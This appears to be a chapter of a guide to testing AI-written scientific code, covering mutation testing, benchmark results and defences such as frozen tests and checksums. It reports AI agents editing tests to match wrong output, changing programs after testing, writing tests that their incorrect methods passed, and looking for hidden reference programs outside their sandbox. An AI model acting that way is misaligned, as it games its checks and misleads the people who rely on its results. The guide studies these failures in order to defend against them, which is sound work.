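Even without leakage, a classifier may predict the right label by picking up a confounder. In the design with ten samples, a classifier can predict treatment with 80% accuracy by identifying the site from the gene data, even if the drug does nothing. Holding out whole samples doesn't prevent this, because treatments are split between sites in the same uneven way in the held-out samples. To measure how much the site could explain, the tester can train a second classifier on the site label alone. If it also reaches 80%, the gene data have not improved on the accuracy available from the site label.

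Cross-validation can't test for patterns that aren't in the data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents' models on flights from the following year, the models kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. A batch classifier trained on the blood cells likewise gives no information about how the script will handle a third site.

A classifier can also be accurate on damaged data. Like silhouette width and LISI, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives the same result with natural logarithms as with base 2. Classifiers built from decision trees generally depend only on the order of the values in each column, so they can remain accurate even when a distortion stretches some values much more than others. The treatment effects would still be wrong, because they depend on the scale.

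Low batch accuracy may mean the classifier is too weak. Suppose the cells from batch 1 form two clouds, around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those from batch 2 form two more, around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight line, can do no better than about 50% if the four clouds are equal in size and symmetrical. A nearest-neighbour classifier scores close to 100% if the clouds are compact. The tester should try at least one classifier of each kind and, for batches, take the highest balanced accuracy as the result. With many classifiers, the highest score will be slightly too high by luck, so the permutation test should repeat the choice of classifier after every shuffle.

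## Testing the checks themselves

A passed test is evidence that a script is correct only if an incorrect script would probably have failed. Code can pass a check because hardly any fault would make it fail. For example, a classifier that is too weak makes any embedding look well mixed.

Suppose 30% of scripts like the blood-cell one contain a serious fault, and correct scripts always pass the tests. If the tests catch 90% of the faulty scripts, a script that passes has a 4% chance of being faulty. If they catch only 10%, the chance is 28%, barely below the original 30%. A pass looks the same in both cases, but the laboratory can tell the two sets of tests apart by putting faults into the script on purpose and checking whether the tests fail.

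### Planting faults

Software engineers call this mutation testing. The tester works on a copy of the script:

1. Run every check on the unaltered script and confirm that it passes.
2. Make one small, plausible change to the copy.
3. Run all the checks on the changed copy, with the same data and seeds, and record which ones fail.
4. If none fails, find out whether the change can alter the results for any valid input. If it can't, discard the change. If it can, count it as missed.
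5. Undo the change and repeat with another one. The detection rate is the number of faults caught divided by the number not discarded.

The first step matters because a test that always fails would catch every planted fault. Together, noisy checks can come close to always failing. If 30 independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will fail on a correct script 79% of the time. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering code, therefore counts a test as successful only if a correct program passes it and every program in a set known to be wrong fails it. GPT-5, the best test writer among the models evaluated, averaged 73.8% on this measure.

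Here are five changes that a tester might make to the blood-cell script.

| Planted change | Effect on the results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract treated from untreated | Every effect changes sign | Count it |
| Require more than 10 counts instead of at least 10 | Drops a gene only if a sample that it needs has exactly 10 | Count it |
| Return "missing" for 19 cells or fewer, instead of fewer than 20 | None, since cells come in whole numbers | Discard it |
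| Take the median of the two site differences instead of their average | None with two sites | Discard it, unless the script will also handle three or more sites |
| Add 1 to the summed counts instead of the counts per million | Small, and largest for genes with low activity | Count it |

The second change is worth keeping, even though the output stays the same on most datasets. Under the specification, exactly 10 counts is enough, so an unchanged output means that the test data lack a gene with exactly 10 counts. Adding one is easy, and finding such gaps is the main practical benefit of planting faults.

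Test data containing only highly active genes can miss the last change. Suppose each sample has 2 million counts for a cell type, and the generator plants an effect of 0.5. For a gene that starts at 5 counts per million, the correct script returns 0.43 and the altered one returns 0.46. For a gene that starts at 100 counts per million, the two results differ by only 0.002, so a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would miss the fault.

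If nobody wants to read the script, a second language model can make the changes and write a one-line description of each. The tester then runs the original script and each altered version on the same few thousand small random datasets. Any difference in output proves that the change affects the results. If the outputs never differ, someone has to read the description of that change.

### What 20 out of 20 means

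Suppose the tester makes 24 changes and discards four, and the checks catch the other 20. The observed miss rate is zero, but luck may have helped. If the checks really miss a share q of such faults, the probability of catching all 20 is (1 − q)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139,

so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 14%. If the checks had caught 18 of the 20, the bound would be about 28%. To bring it below 5%, they would have to catch 59 out of 59.

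The bound applies only to faults like the planted ones. The calculation assumes that the planted faults are independent draws from the faults the script might contain, which they seldom are. Twenty ways of getting a logarithm wrong, for example, are closer to one independent fault than to 20. Planting faults by changing symbols also reveals little about whether the checks would catch a missing step or a misread specification. The tester should therefore plant some misreadings, such as averaging the cells' logarithms instead of adding their counts, along with bugs found earlier in the project. The model that wrote the script is a poor choice for planting faults, because it is unlikely to plant a misreading that it treats as correct. Separately written programs have common-mode failures for much the same reason.

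### Writing code and writing tests are different skills

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) extended FEM-Bench with harder problems. The finite element method (FEM) predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small elements and solving the equations for all of them together. The study's 17 tasks cover 11 distinct problems, because some problems are repeated with more or fewer ready-made helper functions. Each task comes with a detailed specification.

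Fifteen models each wrote five programs per task, each in a single reply and without running anything. In separate trials, they wrote tests for the same tasks. Hamdi and colleagues compared the programs' output with a hidden reference program's output, and scored the tests by whether the reference program passed them and the known wrong programs failed them.

The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts at a program is correct and the chance that all three are.

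| Model | Programs correct | Tests successful | At least one of three correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% | 95.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% | 70.6% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% | 49.4% | 14.1% |

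Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but only half of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote far fewer correct programs but came third at writing tests. The percentages for programs and tests measure different things, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but the models clearly rank differently on the two tasks.

On some tasks, Fable's success at writing programs differed sharply from its success at writing tests. On a plate-bending task with all the helper functions supplied, it wrote a correct program every time, yet none of its tests succeeded. Another task asked for the shape functions of a triangular element, which describe how a quantity varies across it. All the models together solved this task in only four of 75 trials, and two of those successes were Fable's. Every test Fable wrote for it succeeded, perhaps because a test can check a property of the right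 answer without computing the answer.

The test scores depend on which tests the model is asked to write and which wrong programs the benchmark includes. Fable's tests scored 0% on one version of a vibration task and 100% on another. The scores don't measure how well a model finds mistakes in its own code, which Hamdi and colleagues examined separately.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

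The last two columns of the table come from the same five trials. There are ten ways to pick three of them. If three of the five programs are correct, every group of three contains at least one correct program, but only one group is entirely correct. The chance of at least one success is then 100%, and the chance of three successes is 10%.

The first figure is relevant to a laboratory that can recognise the correct program. Without a good check, generating three scripts only adds the problem of choosing between them. The second figure is more relevant to someone who generates a script for each new study and trusts it.

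Hamdi and colleagues also tested six of the models as agents, which could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. They used two agent programs, their own minimal SimpleAgent and the general-purpose OpenHands. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts rose from 90.6% to 96.5%, and its chance of succeeding all three times rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. With OpenHands, its chance of succeeding all three times reached 78.8%, the highest for any of the six models with either program.

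The effect of running code varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of at least one success rose by ten percentage points with SimpleAgent, but its chance of three successes stayed at about 38%. Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, SimpleAgent raised the number of correct programs in 41 and lowered it in 12. OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18, partly because 83 of its 510 trials ran out of tokens or time.

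### Why wrong programs passed their authors' tests

The agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. The agent had run some kind of check in every one of these cases. Hamdi and colleagues identified six categories of reasons the checks failed to prevent the submission, and one case can belong to several.

| Problem with the agent's checking | Cases | Share of 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
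| Tests covered too little | 182 | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube aligned with the axes. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Tests checked only general properties | 175 | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetrical matrix and sensible rigid motion as proof that its program was correct. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Tests shared the program's mistake | 71 | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the program and the expected results. |
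| Agent changed the test to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong one. |
| Agent changed the program after testing | 15 | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests had passed. The new version gave a negative value for accumulated permanent strain, which is impossible. |
| Tests were too lenient | 11 | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

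The two most common problems occurred together in 137 cases. General properties are worth testing, but many wrong programs also satisfy them. In the blood-cell study, checking that each sample's counts per million add up to a million would catch a wrong total and almost nothing else.

Three language models assigned the categories behind these shares after seeing the reference program and the benchmark's results. They agreed completely on only 104 cases, and a fourth model settled the other 145. "Tests covered too little" is also easy to assign in hindsight, because any fault the tests missed must have been in something they didn't cover well enough. Hamdi and colleagues classified only wrong submissions, and many of the correct ones may have had equally narrow tests, so the shares don't show how much difference better testing would have made.

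Still, the categories need different remedies. More test data would help with the first, but not with an agent that works out the expected results from its own misreading or that edits the test.

### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues then tried using two agents, with one model writing the program and another testing it. The tester saw the specification and could run a compiled copy of the program, but could not read the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests and reran them on each new version. The coder received written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester could approve a submission.

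With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 92.9% of submissions were correct, and the chance of three successes in three attempts was 88.8%. With the roles reversed, 84.7% were correct. When the models wrote programs in a single reply, Astra got 68.8% correct and Fable 79.4%.

In one run, the tester, Astra, exposed errors that a comparison with an exact solution had missed. The task was to compute how a rubber-like material deforms, and Fable's first program matched the exact solution to about 11 decimal places. But that solution described a uniform deformation, which exercises little of the program. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After a correction, four still failed. Astra then shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move the interior by that amount too, but a point inside ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced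 this to a wrong derivative. Fable's third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had accumulated by then, as well as the benchmark's own.

The case for separation is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The study did not test Astra or Fable working alone as an agent, so some of the gain may have come from being able to run code or from the extra computation. Fable's programs became more consistent when Astra tested them but hardly improved on average, from 87.1% correct without testing to 88.2%. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and it covers only one pair of models.

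The testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. All six wrong programs that Fable approved came from two tasks, the triangular shape functions and a plate-bending task without helper functions, so a separate tester can be wrong about the same hard problem as the coder.

The developers of MHCflurry, the immunology program whose move to a new library Li and colleagues describe, had a similar experience when two agents took turns writing and reviewing the code. The agents caught different errors, but their reviews sometimes encouraged unnecessary additions that introduced new bugs.

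### How code becomes fitted to its checks

Tests become less useful when an agent revises its code until they pass. The agent learns about the test from each failure, and the easiest way to pass may do little to make the code meet the specification.

An agent that writes its own tests can write ones that its incorrect code passes. One project that Li and colleagues collected, svb, is a library that compresses the integers in files from a type of DNA sequencer. The agent repeatedly replaced the specified method with a simplified, incorrect one and wrote plausible tests that this method passed. The developer caught the substitutions by reading the code at every iteration.

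It is easy to write such a test by accident because it can look thorough. For example, a test might compress some numbers, decompress them and compare the result with the original. Any two functions that undo each other will pass, even if they use the wrong file format or don't compress at all. Decompressing the file with an established library is a much better test, and svb's automatic tests now include exchanges of this kind with an existing library.

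In another project, GPT-5.5 tried to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from long stretches of sequence. It tested its ideas on a small artificial genome of 12 million letters. Some early proposals suited only that genome, such as fixing the size of a data structure to match it or cutting the number of rounds of error correction. More detailed instructions stopped these proposals.

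The developer judged promising versions on a separate artificial genome of 200 million letters. A version was acceptable only if it put the reads in the same order as the original program. The best version cut the running time by 25.1%, from 817 to 612 seconds. On real reads from a human chromosome, it cut the time by 14.7%, from 735 to 627 seconds.

The smaller gain is still real, and the output hardly changed, with the number of overlaps between reads differing by only 43 out of 10.77 million. The gain may have shrunk mostly because real reads have different errors and repeats from artificial ones. Selection may also have contributed, since 25.1% was the best result among several versions on the larger artificial genome.

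Picking the top-scoring version inflates the reported score even when no version exploits the test. Suppose 500 versions of a program are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 500 scores will be about 0.03 too high. Scoring that version once on new data removes this bias.

### Optimising a score on purpose

Sometimes a higher score is the aim of the work. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that searches for code with the best possible score. *Nature* published the study in May 2026, as Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*.

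A language model rewrites a program, and ERA runs and scores the new version, then picks a version to rewrite next. It favours high-scoring versions but adds a bonus for those it has seldom built on, so it can go back to an older version when recent changes stop helping. For batch correction of single-cell data, each search covered 500 versions and took about seven hours. The score averaged metrics for mixing and for preserved biology, like those discussed earlier.

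There is a good case for working this way. Embeddings have no ground truth, so a better method is a sensible goal, and few researchers have time to try 500 variants of an idea. Aygün and colleagues also designed the test carefully. ERA improved its programs on 20,000 cells, and they used another 20,000 from the same dataset to choose between repeated searches. The final comparison used six other datasets, with 1.7 million cells in total, from a public benchmark with 13 metrics.

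Of the 87 methods that ERA produced, 40 beat every published method on the benchmark's leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than ComBat, the leading published method. That figure probably overstates the improvement slightly, since it comes from the highest scorer of 87, but selection can't explain why nearly half of the methods beat all the published ones.

The best method also makes sense to a reader. It first corrects the data with ComBat and then applies BBKNN, which looks for each cell's nearest neighbours in every batch separately. When the researchers added by hand the same ComBat step to the published version of BBKNN, its results improved too. Experts who read ERA's programs found that nearly all of them followed the method they were supposed to.

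Testing on data from other studies protects against code that fits only one dataset, but not against a flaw in the score, because the search and the final test use the same kind of score. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) that *Nature* released with the article, one referee observed that the benchmark's cell types come from clusters produced by other models, so they are not a clear ground truth. The same referee warned that mixing cells from different patients probably removes real biological differences. Another referee warned more generally that automated systems can exploit accidental patterns in a metric.

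In their replies, Aygün and colleagues agree that designing the score remains the user's job, and that the user may have to revise it when a program scores well but misses the scientific goal. To notice the miss, someone has to look at something the score leaves out.

In the blood-cell study, a programmer might erase the drug's effect from the embedding by accident, but 500 rounds of selection for a high mixing score would favour code that erases it. After that selection, the score is no longer an independent check. The laboratory could add an artificial cell state to a few treated monocytes and require that it stay visible after correction. Passing this test is evidence that the correction preserves biological differences, as long as the test isn't part of the score.

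A held-out test can also be easier than the real task. ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official combined forecast. But Aygün and colleagues made the ERA forecasts afterwards, using the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the official forecasters could use only the data available each week.

### Held-out cases and frozen tests

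The laboratory can divide its test cases into a development set and an acceptance set. The agent may run the development cases any number of times. The acceptance cases stay hidden from the agent, and the tester runs them only when the script seems finished.

Once the agent has revised the script in response to a failed acceptance case, that case belongs with the development cases and needs a replacement. A synthetic data generator can produce one from a new seed and new parameters. Real data are harder to replace, so it makes sense to save a public dataset from another laboratory for the end.

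The acceptance cases, like the true values behind synthetic data, must be inaccessible to the agent. In preliminary runs of the finite element study, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues ran OpenHands in an isolated container. OpenHands still had internet access, and some agents downloaded files from the earlier benchmark's public repository.

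Freezing the tests prevents an agent from changing an expected result to match its output. The simplest way is to make the test files read-only and record a checksum for each. If a test is wrong, a person should correct it and cite the line of the specification that the test contradicts. The tester should then rerun every check on the current script and plant again any faults that the old test had caught.

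The acceptance tests, like the synthetic data generator, need a separate author. A model from another company can do much of this work, but a person should make the final decision on questions that models judge badly. The developer of kuva, a plotting library in the field report, found that agents would declare a plot correct even when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong. A person now looks at more than 900 test plots before each release.

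### Proving which version passed

These checks don't help if the laboratory runs a different script from the one it tested. Agents changed their program after testing in 15 cases, 14 of them with SimpleAgent. SimpleAgent allowed a submission whenever the last piece of code had run without crashing, and did not check that the submitted program was the one the agent had tested.

A checksum ensures that the real analysis uses the same script that was tested. The program that runs the tests computes a checksum for the script and saves it with the test results, the versions of all packages and the settings. Before the real analysis starts, a second program computes the checksum again and stops if the two differ. Editing even a comment will then require a new test run, but this is worthwhile because nobody has to decide whether an edit was harmless.
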